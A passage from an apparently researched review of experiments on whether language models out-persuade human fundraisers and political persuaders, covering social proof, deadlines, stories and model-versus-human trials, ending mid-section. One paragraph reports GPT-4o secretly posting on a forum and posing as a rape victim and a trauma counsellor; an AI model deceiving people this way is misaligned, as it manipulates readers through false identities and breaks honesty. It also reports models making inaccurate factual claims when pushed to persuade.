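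None of this shows that people are more varied. The river is a very old metaphor for time, and human writers might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Anyone who now asks online workers to write appeals without AI will have to check for the same problem.

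Repetition may not matter much if each reader sees only one appeal, but it could matter more when the same people receive many messages. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the models' advantage over human persuaders shrank over repeated exchanges with the same participants. The researchers suggest that repetitive sentence structures and rhetoric may have contributed, but participants may also have grown warier after the models gave them wrong answers.

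## Do urgency, social proof and stories work?

Knowing many persuasive techniques helps a persuader only if they change what people do. Of the three, social proof has the best support from experiments with real donations, although the gain depends on the audience and the figure they hear. Short deadlines haven't reliably brought in more gifts. The evidence for stories comes mostly from research on appeals about a single victim, and other researchers who repeated the best-known study did not find the same large effect.

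### Social proof

Every semester the University of Zurich asks its students whether they want to add a few francs to their fees for two charitable funds. In *Social Comparisons and Pro-social Behavior*, Frey and Meier (2004) had the university tell 1,000 randomly chosen students that 64% of students had contributed in the past, and another 1,000 that 46% had. Both figures were true. One came from a recent semester and the other from a ten-year average. Of the students who saw the higher figure, 77.0% gave to at least one fund, compared with 74.7% of those who saw the lower figure and 72.9% of those who saw neither.

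Chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 77.0% and 74.7% almost a quarter of the time. The effect became clearer, at 4.6 percentage points, when Frey and Meier accounted for how often each student had given before. The figures hardly affected the students who had always given, who were more than half of the total, or the roughly one in ten who never had. The students who responded had given in some semesters but not others.

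Frey and Meier also asked some students to guess how many others gave. Students who guessed 64% were about 11.5 points more likely to give than students who guessed 46%. That difference is more than twice the effect of telling people those figures, probably because generous people assume others are generous too. So anyone who learned about social proof by observing who gives, without an experiment, would overestimate its effect.

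In a related test at the same university, students responded similarly whether they read the share who gave or the same statistic stated as the share who didn't. The statistic seems to have mattered more than its wording.

Shang and Croson (2009), in *A Field Experiment in Charitable Contribution*, tested whether social proof changes the size of a gift. Listeners phoned an American public radio station to pledge money. Before asking for the amount, the person answering the phone told some callers that another member had given $75, $180 or $300, and mentioned no other gift to the rest. The 538 callers in the analysis had already decided to give. Those who heard about the $300 gift pledged $119.70 on average, 12% more than the $106.72 pledged by callers who heard no figure. Mentioning $75 had no detectable effect, and mentioning $180 had an effect only in some analyses.

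The size of the $300 effect is uncertain. After adjustments for the type of caller and the time of the call, estimates ranged from about $11 to $40, depending on how the analysis treated unusually large gifts. Hearing about the $300 gift did not seem to reduce later giving. Among new members, 32% of those who had heard about it gave again a year later, compared with 12% of those who had heard no figure.

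The effect was clear only for new members, who presumably knew less about what a normal gift was. Murphy, Batmunkh and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment in *The Impact of Social Information on the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* and found no effect. Most of their donors were renewing members, so the two results are compatible.

Social proof can also lower donations. In *The impact of downward social information on contribution decisions* (2008), Croson and Shang told renewing members about someone else's gift that was larger or smaller than their own from the year before. Members moved their donations towards the figure they heard, whether it was higher or lower. This may help explain why renewing members showed no average response in the other radio experiment. A fixed figure such as $180 is above some members' last gift and below others', so the increases and decreases could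 cancel out.

Knowing that social proof works is therefore not enough to use it well. Shang and Croson chose $300 because it was at about the 90th percentile of past gifts in the station's records. A person or model without those records could easily pick a figure that lowers donations.

### Urgency

Damgaard and Gravert (2014), in *Now or never! The effect of deadlines on charitable giving*, emailed or texted about 62,000 past donors to DanChurchAid, a large Danish charity. An anonymous donor would add about $2 to each email gift and $1 to each text gift, but only if the gift arrived before a deadline. Missing the deadline therefore had a real, if small, cost. These are the shares who gave:

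| Channel | Deadline | Gave |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 3 days | 0.36% |
| Email | 10 days | 0.34% |
| Email | 34 days | 0.31% |
| Text message | Midnight the next day | 3.92% |
| Text message | 3 days | 3.92% |
| Text message | About a month | 3.48% |

None of the differences within a channel is statistically significant, but even this large experiment doesn't rule out a useful effect. For the text messages, the data are compatible with anything from 7% fewer donors under a short deadline to about a third more. Most gifts came in the first two or three days whatever the deadline was, a pattern Damgaard and Gravert call "now or never".

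Short deadlines had a clearer downside. About 3% of people given a short deadline by text message unsubscribed, twice the share among those given a month. In another email group, a reminder three days before the 10-day deadline raised the number of donors from 30 to 46 but also raised unsubscriptions by 75%. The reminder both repeated the request and stressed the deadline, so the experiment can't show which brought in the extra gifts.

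The version of the study that Damgaard and Gravert published in 2017 covers about 53,000 of these donors and also finds no effect on whether people gave. According to *Longer deadlines make people donate more money*, a summary by the business school Aarhus BSS, people with longer deadlines did give larger amounts. Damgaard thinks people who feel pushed quickly agree to give but give less. The evidence for larger gifts looks thin. In the 2014 version, only nine people in the 34-day email group gave anything. The paper puts their average gift at 417 kroner but their total at 1,650, which would make the average 183, almost the same as the averages of 169 and 182 in the groups with shorter deadlines.

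Urgent wording did not increase donations in *Small matches and charitable giving* (2011), for which Karlan, List and Shafir sent letters to nearly 20,000 past donors. Some of the letters included a line such as "now is the time to give". Offers to match each gift before a deadline also had little effect. In the full sample, these offers raised giving only after the deadline had passed.

In *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion*, Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2021) tested an appeal with no deadline, which the Danish experiment and the matching offers did not. They wrote to 3,276 New Zealanders and promised to give $10 to charity for each person who completed a five-minute online survey. The response rate was 8.3% with no deadline, 6.6% with a one-week deadline and 5.5% with a one-month deadline. People given a month seem to have felt free to put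 the letter aside. Only 21 of them answered in the first three days, compared with 34 who had a week and 41 who had no deadline.

The evidence for a difference between a one-month deadline and no deadline is fairly strong. The difference between a one-week deadline and no deadline could be due to chance, since a simple comparison of response rates gives a p-value of about 0.13. Knowles and colleagues report it as significant, but they clustered the standard errors in their regression by mailing, and three mailings are too few for that method to be reliable. The task also required time, not money.

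Deadlines work differently when people stand to gain something themselves. Knowles and colleagues recount an experiment by Tversky and Shafir, who offered students $5 to return a long questionnaire. Of the students given five days, 60% returned it, compared with 42% of those given three weeks and 25% of those given no deadline. Shu and Gneezy also found that people were more likely to use café and cinema vouchers that expired sooner. A model that learned about deadlines mainly from shop offers could therefore use them in charity appeals, where the evidence doesn't support them.

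All these experiments tested deadlines or general calls to act now. A worsening flood is a much better reason to hurry than a matching offer that ends on Friday, and it may well have a larger effect.

### Stories

Research on stories in fundraising has focused on the identifiable-victim effect, the tendency to give more to a specific person than to unnamed people with the same need. For *Sympathy and callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid people $5 to complete a survey, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. In one experiment, people who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43.

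Small and colleagues also taught some people that donors tend to give more to one identified victim than to many victims. These people gave less to the identified victim but no more to the others, so total giving fell. If that is right, a writer who adds careful reasoning to a moving story could raise less money than one who tells only the story.

It's unclear how much of the effect comes from the story. Two earlier experiments in *Helping a victim or helping the victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) gave people no personal details about those they could help. In the field experiment, people gave more to a charity when it had already chosen a family from a list than when it had yet to choose one. A writer can use this without telling a story, just by saying that the charity has chosen someone.

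A meta-analysis of 41 studies found a much smaller effect than the Rokia experiment suggests. The average correlation between identifying a victim and the amount of help given was 0.05, where 0 means no relation. The effect was reliable mainly for a single victim, or under conditions such as a photograph of a child in poverty who was largely not to blame for needing help.

Maier and colleagues then tried to replicate the Rokia experiment. FORRT's entry on *Sympathy and callousness*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists their attempt as failed. The type of victim explained 0.0% of the variation in donations (95% confidence interval 0.0% to 0.3%). However, the donations were hypothetical, whereas participants in the original experiment gave real money. Maier and colleagues also reanalysed the meta-analysis and found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results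 were more likely to be published.

The replication makes a doubling of donations very unlikely, at least for hypothetical gifts, but it doesn't exclude the small average effect. That effect, a correlation of 0.05, explains 0.25% of the variation (0.05²), which is just inside the interval. A preregistered replication of another well-known experiment, with 2,003 Americans, also found no difference in willingness to contribute to help a single identified victim or a single unidentified one.

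Appeals may still do better with one victim than with many. *Helping one or helping many?* pooled 95 samples with 13,259 people and found that people helped less when there were more victims. In the invented appeal for a village well, the number of children might therefore matter more than Amina's name. But these experiments varied the number of victims and how much readers knew about them. They did not compare a story with an equally detailed description of the same person, so they provide little evidence about the effect of narrative framing itself.

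### Stories from an AI

Readers may respond differently to a story when they know that an AI is telling it. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes three experiments by Thomas Talhelm and colleagues, who told participants whether each appeal came from a human or an AI fundraiser. In the first, 345 people read about a fictional girl with a serious illness, told either in the first person or in the third. Each then divided 100 tokens between the girl and themselves. The research paper's title refers to donation intentions, but the researchers later converted the tokens into real money. These were the average gifts:

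| Fundraiser | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 69.8 tokens | 44.8 tokens |
| Human | 50.2 tokens | 74.7 tokens |

Writing in the first person raised donations by 25 tokens when the fundraiser was an AI and lowered them by almost as much when the fundraiser was human. Talhelm had expected readers to find it strange for an AI to write in the first person. In a second experiment, with 355 people and a story about a student who had lost her parents, sympathy explained the pattern, with no role found for credibility. In a third, with 663 people and a disaster appeal, the pattern disappeared when the appeal described an anonymous group.

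If these results hold, copying good human fundraisers could be a mistake for a model whose readers know it is an AI, because the third person worked best for human fundraisers and worst for AI ones. There is reason for caution, though, because wording rarely has effects this large and the participants were dividing tokens they had just received. Judging by the standard errors, each gap is about one standard deviation, roughly ten times the average identifiable-victim effect. The experiments also compared the stated source of an appeal, so they don't show whether AI-written stories are better or worse than human ones.

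*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasive text on a task with right and wrong answers. The 320 participants judged whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. All of them saw an AI's prediction, and some also saw an explanation that GPT-4o wrote in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

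People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. A more persuasive style did not increase this further, and the extreme style seemed to reduce it. Accuracy did not improve in any condition, partly because people given explanations also followed the AI more often when it was wrong. The study's "narratives" were prose explanations, not stories about particular events, so it is weak evidence about storytelling. It does suggest that telling a model to be more persuasive can make it exaggerate more without making people more likely to follow it.

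### Small effects that vary

In 2021, the communication scholars Daniel O'Keefe and Hans Hoeken argued that message design choices make little difference to persuasion and that persuaders can't count on them. They reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, including whether to use a narrative. The average effects were small, typically a correlation of about 0.10. The option that did better on average did worse in some settings, even when they looked only at studies that met particular conditions.

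The second part of the argument relies on prediction intervals, which estimate where the true effect in a new setting is likely to fall. If the average is known precisely, a 95% prediction interval is roughly

> average effect ± 1.96 × τ

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effect between settings. Suppose a technique has an average effect of 0.10 and τ is 0.12. The interval then runs from −0.14 to 0.34, and if effects follow a normal distribution, the technique backfires in about 20% of settings. A fundraiser who reads only that it "works" would be wrong one time in five.

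A review of reviews on charitable giving by Saeri and colleagues (2022) is consistent with this. They combined 21 systematic reviews and found an average correlation of 0.08 between fundraising interventions and donations. The best-supported advice was to emphasise individual beneficiaries, make donations visible, describe their impact and make them tax-deductible. It did not include setting deadlines, and the advice about individual beneficiaries predates the failed replication by Maier and colleagues.

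Small effects can matter at scale, and a correlation can look tiny because few people give. In the Danish emails, the reminder increased the number of donors by about half, yet the correlation between getting a reminder and giving was only about 0.014. Shang and Croson calculate that a 12% increase in individual gifts would be worth at least $78 million a year to American public broadcasting. That figure is too optimistic because it assumes that renewing members also respond, but even a fraction of it would easily cover the cost of adding a sentence to a phone call.

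Large field experiments support this reply only for some messages. *An experimental test of fundraising appeals targeting donor and recipient benefits* covered 540,000 Alaskans. People who received an appeal about how giving benefits the donor were 6.6% more likely to give, and gave 23% more, than those who received no such appeal. An appeal about the benefits to recipients had no detectable effect on average donations. Some gains may also come at other charities' expense, since *Giving from Cues* argues that an appeal's framing can redirect donations by changing which needs come to mind.

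Another reply is that effects vary, but a good persuader knows which technique suits which setting. The radio experiments partly support this, because Shang and Croson correctly predicted that new members would respond more than renewing ones. O'Keefe and Hoeken's findings count against it, because the effects aren't dependable even under the conditions researchers have identified so far. An experienced fundraiser might know things about an audience that no study has measured, but that is hard to check.

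The hypothesis depends heavily on whether a model can do this matching. Suppose every technique has an average effect of 0.10 and a τ of 0.12, as above, and that the effects vary independently. A writer who picks techniques at random gets 0.10 on average, whether the repertoire contains three techniques or ten. A writer who always picks the best one for the setting averages about 0.20 with three techniques and 0.28 with ten. A wide repertoire therefore helps a model little unless it can tell which techniques will work on its readers. Models have done poorly at this for the kind of choice fundraisers face, as the tests with Upworthy's headlines showed.

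## Do model-written appeals raise more money than human ones?

Models raised more money than people did in three recent experiments, and about as much in a fourth. In those three, the models' lead ranged from a fraction of a cent per post to nearly 15 pence per conversation, and participants gave from a bonus that the researchers had just offered them. Commentators disagree about whether a charity could expect a similar gain.

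### Two experiments with short posts

In both experiments, Caffier and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and showed each of them six Twitter-style posts of at most 280 characters. The posts asked for money for six real cancer research charities. Participants could keep a $0.10 bonus or divide it among the charities. GPT-4.5 had written three of the posts and people had written the other three, but participants did not know this.

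The first experiment had 658 participants. Its human writers were 16 students trained in behavioural science, who could look things up online but not use a language model. The average model-written post drew 14.2% of the 10-cent bonus, and the average human-written post drew 12.7%. If the two kinds of post were equally effective, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 1.4% of the time.

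For the second experiment, with 642 participants, the researchers paid 164 ordinary Americans to write 327 posts and added an incentive, promising $10 each to the writers of the ten that raised the most. Even so, the gap widened to 13.3% for model-written posts against 10.5% for human ones. Caffier and colleagues think this may be because the students in the first experiment were better writers than the members of the public.

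The second experiment used the same GPT-4.5 posts as the first, so it is a new test of human writers but not of the model. If GPT-4.5 produced an unusually good batch, both results overstate its ability. The statistical analysis also allowed for differences between participants and between charities, but not between writers. With only 16 students, a few weak writers could account for a good part of the gap in the first experiment, so the evidence that models beat such students in general is weaker than the 1.4% implies.

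Both experiments also tested personalisation. Of the three posts from each source, one was generic, one addressed people of the reader's own age, sex, politics and religiosity, and one addressed a different group. Posts for the reader's own group raised more than generic ones only in the second experiment. Readers in that experiment rated GPT-4.5's posts for the wrong group 4.55 out of 7 for persuasiveness, compared with 4.94 for its generic posts. Human posts for the wrong group did no worse than generic human posts, probably because people had tailored them less noticeably. Readers still rated the model's posts for the wrong group at least as highly as human posts for the right group, which averaged 4.53.

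These ratings are only a rough guide to donations. The correlation between how persuasive a participant found a post and how much they gave was 0.34 in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second.

### How the posts differed

Caffier and colleagues compared the texts on 21 measures, many of them from LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories. The model's posts used longer words, a more varied vocabulary and a more formal style, and were harder to read. The difference in word length was about 2.1 standard deviations. If word lengths follow a normal distribution, the average model-written post had longer words than about 98% of the human ones.

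GPT-4.5 also used more positive and more moral language, by roughly one standard deviation each. The amount of negative language didn't differ significantly in either experiment. An appeal about a worsening emergency would normally contain negative words, so we see no sign that the model relied on that kind of urgency more than people did. Length can't explain GPT-4.5's lead in both experiments, because its posts were a little shorter than the students' (36 words against 39) but longer than the public's (30 words).

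The analysis compares two groups of posts but doesn't test whether, for example, posts with more moral words drew larger gifts. It also reports no measure of spelling or grammar mistakes, so it can't show how much of the advantage comes from cleaner writing.

Most importantly for the hypothesis, nobody coded the posts for urgency, social proof or narrative framing. A 280-character post has room for all three, since the invented appeal for a village well is only 233 characters long without its labels. The two experiments used 927 different posts, 300 by GPT-4.5 and 627 by people, and two coders could probably code them all in a few days.

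### What dividing ten cents can show

All six posts competed for the same ten cents, so money that went to one charity could not go to another. To check their result, Caffier and colleagues looked at how people who gave something split their donations. Model-written posts received 52.7% of the donated money in the first experiment and 55.3% in the second. This confirms that readers favoured those posts, but it doesn't show whether using them would raise a charity's total income. A reader who gives two cents to the post they like best might have given the same amount to a human-written post if it had been the only one on the page.

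Seeing the posts side by side also encourages people to compare them, which could turn a slight preference into a difference in how much money each post gets. On social media, people see appeals one at a time between unrelated posts, and mostly scroll past them.

The participants were unusually willing to give. In the first experiment 90% gave away at least part of the bonus, and in the second 77% did. By contrast, about one in 300 of the past donors whom Damgaard and Gravert emailed in Denmark gave. Wording that affects how willing givers split a few cents of bonus money may not affect whether people donate their own.

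Neither group of human writers included professional fundraising copywriters. Caffier and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that volunteers, researchers and office staff write many charities' posts. That is reasonable for small charities, but the hypothesis covers every human writer, "no matter how experienced and skilled". These experiments can't show that a model beats skilled writers.

### Save the Children

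Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested professionals in conversation rather than in written appeals. In their first three experiments, models changed people's opinions more than laypeople, champion debaters and canvassers did. For the fourth, on fundraising, they recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

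The experiment had 2,888 participants. Of these, 1,528 chatted by text with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and 1,019 with a canvasser. The other 341 chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person. A typical conversation had five exchanges and took ten minutes. Afterwards, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

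Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude raised them by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). People who had talked to Claude were 6 percentage points more likely to give anything, and those who gave donated about 13 pence more. Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude as more than three times as effective. Claude clearly raised more, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

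Some features of the experiment favoured the model. The researchers chose Claude Opus 4.6 because it had done best in their earlier experiments, and gave it a strategy that had worked in a previous study. The canvassers had a week's notice but no paid preparation and no practice with the chat program. They had to type, though they presumably do most of their work aloud. The program also stopped them from pasting in prepared text or writing while they waited for a reply. The comparison is fair for a charity choosing who should answer its text chats, but it is weaker evidence about canvassing on doorsteps.

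Claude's instructions matter for the hypothesis. It was told to use a single strategy, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. It beat professionals by a wide margin without being told to combine urgency, social proof and stories.

Claude may have used other techniques anyway. Participants rated their partner on seven possible ways of prompting a donation, including emotion, anticipated regret and a gradual build-up of commitments. Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, and its largest lead was on helping people form a concrete plan to give, which was not the strategy in its instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people who feel convinced may give their partner high marks for everything. None of the seven was social proof or storytelling. Counting techniques in the conversations would be more informative, but outsiders can't do this because the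 UK AI Security Institute, a government body that supported the work, lets the researchers share only 24 example transcripts.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found a smaller effect on donations (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*). In September 2025, five models talked to people about petitions from eight British organisations. Afterwards, these people gave the organisation 4.9 percentage points more of a bonus of £0.50 to £4 than people who had chatted about something neutral. The experiment had no human persuaders, and the researchers told the models to get people to sign, not to donate. The larger effect for Save the Children could come from the different instructions, the newer model or the better-known charity.

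### Later gifts and disclosure

In September 2026, about four and a half months after the Save the Children conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues invited participants back and gave them a new £1 bonus to keep or donate. By then neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations. The estimated difference between them was 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so most of the original lead had gone. This should concern charities that depend on regular donors, though it may not matter to those that only want one gift during the conversation. The researchers never asked anyone to sign up for monthly payments, however.

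Donors may also react differently once they know that AI was involved. In *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues gave participants fundraising letters written by people or by AI, including some that people had written and AI had edited, or the reverse. All of these letters increased donations by similar amounts, whether a person or AI had written them. When the researchers disclosed that AI had written or edited a letter, the increase disappeared.

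The evidence on disclosure is mixed, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which an AI label did not make messages less persuasive. But a donor may care more than a reader of political arguments about whether the person asking for help is real. Wherever AI-written appeals led in the experiments with posts and with Save the Children, people had not been told that AI wrote them, so a charity that labels its AI-written appeals can't assume the same lead.

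### Older studies found no difference

In the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, models and people had almost exactly the same persuasive effect on average. Dividing each lead in the newer results by the standard deviation of the donations puts them on the same scale. Caffier and colleagues report their standard deviations, and the one for Save the Children can be roughly estimated from the width of the confidence interval.

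| Source | Human persuaders | Model's lead | Lead in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hölbling and colleagues | Various, in seven studies | No clear lead | 0.02 |
| Caffier and colleagues, first experiment | 16 students | 1.5 points of a $0.10 bonus | 0.08 |
| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | 164 members of the public | 2.8 points of a $0.10 bonus | 0.13 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 18 canvassers | 14.7 points of a £1 bonus | About 0.34 |

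The confidence interval for the older meta-analysis runs from −0.05 to 0.09. The lead over the students is close to the upper limit of that range, and the result for Save the Children is well outside it. But about three quarters of the variation among the meta-analysis's 12 comparisons reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so models may have been clearly better in some settings and worse in others.

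Those studies are also old for this field. Hölbling and colleagues ended their search in May 2025, and the studies cover models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single message, and the rest used conversations. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed model, format and subject together, they found that, compared with people, models did much better in conversations than in single messages. But they estimated six numbers from 12 results, and the analysis implied that GPT-3 models persuade better than GPT-4 models, other things being equal. They warn that the analysis may be fitting noise.

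Newer models and live conversation could each have contributed to the larger lead for Save the Children. The experiments with posts and the one with canvassers differ in both respects, and also in the charity, the size of the bonus and the human opponents, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed. The hypothesis is about single written messages, and for those the measured advantage is still small.

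### Would the advantage hold in a real campaign?

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, calls the results of Hackenburg and colleagues definitive and says that AI now beats people at text-based persuasion with real-world consequences. Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose model performed best in the fundraising experiment.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, accepts that models win in experiments but doubts that this carries over to the real world. His best guess is that AI's broad persuasive ability, which includes building relationships and holding attention, lies between that of the median person and that of the median professional. He gives more weight to how little influence AI seems to have in the world than to the experiments. He also objects that the Save the Children donations were fractions of a pound. AppcoUK's record supports this objection. Its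 22,583 donors gave about £36.50 on average, and the most that anyone could give in the experiment was under 3% of that average.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion in the 2026 American midterm elections and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and then did worse than expected from the polls. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot. Tadepalli thinks experiments test persuasion where it is easiest, because participants have agreed to read what the AI writes.

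The election result is weak evidence. Advertisements made with AI aren't conversations, polls miss for many reasons, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. The reply rate is better evidence. Suppose a charity texts 100,000 people, 1.7% of them reply, and Claude's lead of 14.7 pence holds for each reply. The charity would raise about £250 more with Claude answering than with canvassers, which might not cover the cost of the texts. The sum could be much larger with gifts of a realistic size, but the experiment provides no estimate for those.

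Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Researchers who ran the experiments largely agree. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest in their petition study that the main obstacle for AI persuasion may be reaching people and keeping them engaged, not choosing the right technique. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say that long text conversations like theirs are hard to reproduce unless people are paid to take part.

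Linch recounts an experiment that didn't use paid participants, in which researchers in Zurich secretly let GPT-4o post on r/ChangeMyView. Its accounts changed people's minds more often than 98% of the forum's users did. In OpenAI's own test, where hired raters judged arguments written for the same forum, GPT-4o had reached only about the 78th percentile, so laboratory tests can also underestimate a model. But GPT-4o also lied about who it was, posing as a rape victim on one account and a trauma counsellor on another. These made-up experiences may have helped persuade people, and an honest charity can't use them. The forum's members had also asked to hear opposing arguments, so getting their attention was easy.

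Models may be worth using even if they are no more persuasive than people in practice, because they are cheap. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, against about $100 for traditional campaigning. A charity could make a similar saving even if model-written appeals were only as good as its current ones.

The problem of attention also applies less to written appeals than to chats. If a charity sends a copywriter's email to half of its list and a model's email to the other half, the two groups of readers should be about equally inattentive, so any difference in donations comes from the text. None of the experiments above did this, and it would require a large mailing list. Suppose the model's text increased the share of people who give by 12%, in line with its lead over the students. At the response rate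 of the Danish emails, about 0.34%, a charity would need to send each version to roughly 320,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By text message, where close to 4% of the Danish donors gave, about 27,000 people per version would be enough.

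## Do rhetorical techniques explain why models out-persuade people?

Techniques such as stories and social proof seem to explain little of models' advantage over people in long political chats. A better explanation is that models make far more factual claims than a person has time to type. But facts about an issue were less effective at getting people to sign petitions, and they can hardly explain why 36-word posts written by models raised more money than human posts of similar length.

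### Assigning strategies at random

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the persuasive effect in points on a 0-to-100 scale of agreement with a policy.

Each model received one of eight prompts at random. One of them just told it to be as persuasive as possible. Six described a strategy:

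- Information: present plenty of facts and evidence.
- Storytelling: share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative.
- Norms: show that other people agree, especially similar or important ones.
- Moral reframing: connect the policy to the listener's own moral values.
- Deep canvassing: draw out the listener's views before arguing.
- Debate: use rhetorical devices from debates in the British Parliament.

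The eighth prompt matches the hypothesis most closely, because it described all six strategies and let the model use any combination of them or none. The norms prompt covered social proof, and the storytelling prompt covered something close to narrative framing. None of the eight was mainly about urgency.

The information prompt moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the plain instruction to persuade. Storytelling, norms and the combined prompt each beat the plain instruction by at most 1.37 points, if at all. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction. Stetson University's *Bots, Facts, and Persuasion* (2025), an essay for courtroom advocates, concludes that storytelling changed minds less than facts did.

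A model given the plain instruction still uses techniques, however. When models chose their own approach in the audit by Poungpeth and colleagues, they mainly used logical appeals and framing. The experiment therefore measures what naming a strategy adds to a model's default techniques. Some strategies may also suit people better than models. The storytelling prompt asked for personal experiences, which a model doesn't have. Deep canvassing uses up turns on listening, and the conversations lasted at most ten turns.

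A smaller study also found little benefit from sophisticated methods. Argyle (2025) prompted GPT-4 to argue about immigration and schools in several ways. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), personalised messages and interactive chats changed attitudes no more than a single generic message did. Motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change, was often the least effective. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did find a benefit from conversation. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model added another 3.6.

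### Counting the facts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Its counts correlated strongly (0.87) with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Models made the most claims when given the information prompt. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with that prompt and fewer than 10 with other prompts.

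Across the prompts, information density and persuasive effect had a correlation of 0.76, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.99. The interval is wide because the analysis compares only eight prompts, regardless of how many people took part. The slope estimate is more precise, with each additional claim associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38).

The researchers randomly assigned prompts but not the number of claims. A prompt that asks for evidence may also make a model sound more expert or write more, and either could persuade people. Across all the experimental conditions, which also varied the model and its training, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect, a large share for one variable but still less than half.

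Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* concludes that models have no special rhetorical powers and persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments. He finds this reassuring, but the evidence models cite is often wrong. Under the information prompt, only 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The errors don't seem to have made the model more persuasive, since instructing a Llama model to use made-up information did not have that effect.

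Counting claims doesn't cleanly separate facts from techniques. Many catalogues of techniques include citing evidence, and the count includes any social proof that a fact-checker could verify, such as the twelve hundred families in the invented appeal for a village well. But if social proof were the main reason claims persuade, the norms prompt should have done at least as well as the information prompt, and it did worse.

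### Models against champions

Those experiments compared models with one another, not with people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, who ran the Save the Children experiment, had earlier pitted models against people on ten British policy questions. The models always had the information prompt. All the human groups could earn bonuses for persuading people, and most competed for prizes of up to £1,000. These were the effects on opinion, in points on a 100-point scale:

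| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament began with 1,154 people. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy questions and spent about eight hours on paid research. The canvassers had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

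None of the 275 laypeople and debaters appeared to be more persuasive than the average model. The best individual estimate was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the models. People within each group also seemed to differ little from one another, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 points. They presumably had different repertoires of rhetorical techniques, so this small spread suggests that repertoire didn't matter much here. This evidence is tentative because nobody measured the repertoires and each person held relatively few conversations.

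In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying mainly on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and reflective listening, rather than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the models outperformed them by 6.0 points. This is weaker evidence than the results from the randomly assigned prompts, because people chose their own strategies and may have turned to stories when they ran out of facts. It also doesn't show that facts worked better than stories for people.

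### A model at human speed

The models had an obvious advantage in speed and length. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model produced 294 words almost at once. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tried to close this gap by changing the conditions for both the models and the debaters.

Forty-three debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could chat with the model that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they made about 4.6 factual claims per conversation, up from about 3, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. If the model had been winning through a rhetorical technique, the debaters would have had a good opportunity to spot and copy it, although eight hours may be too short to master one.

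Other participants talked to a model that had to write messages about as long as a debater's and wait about 92 seconds before each one. This restricted model tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted model beat the restricted one by 4.2 points.

Multiplying the average length of a message by the average number of messages gives a rough idea of how much each side wrote:

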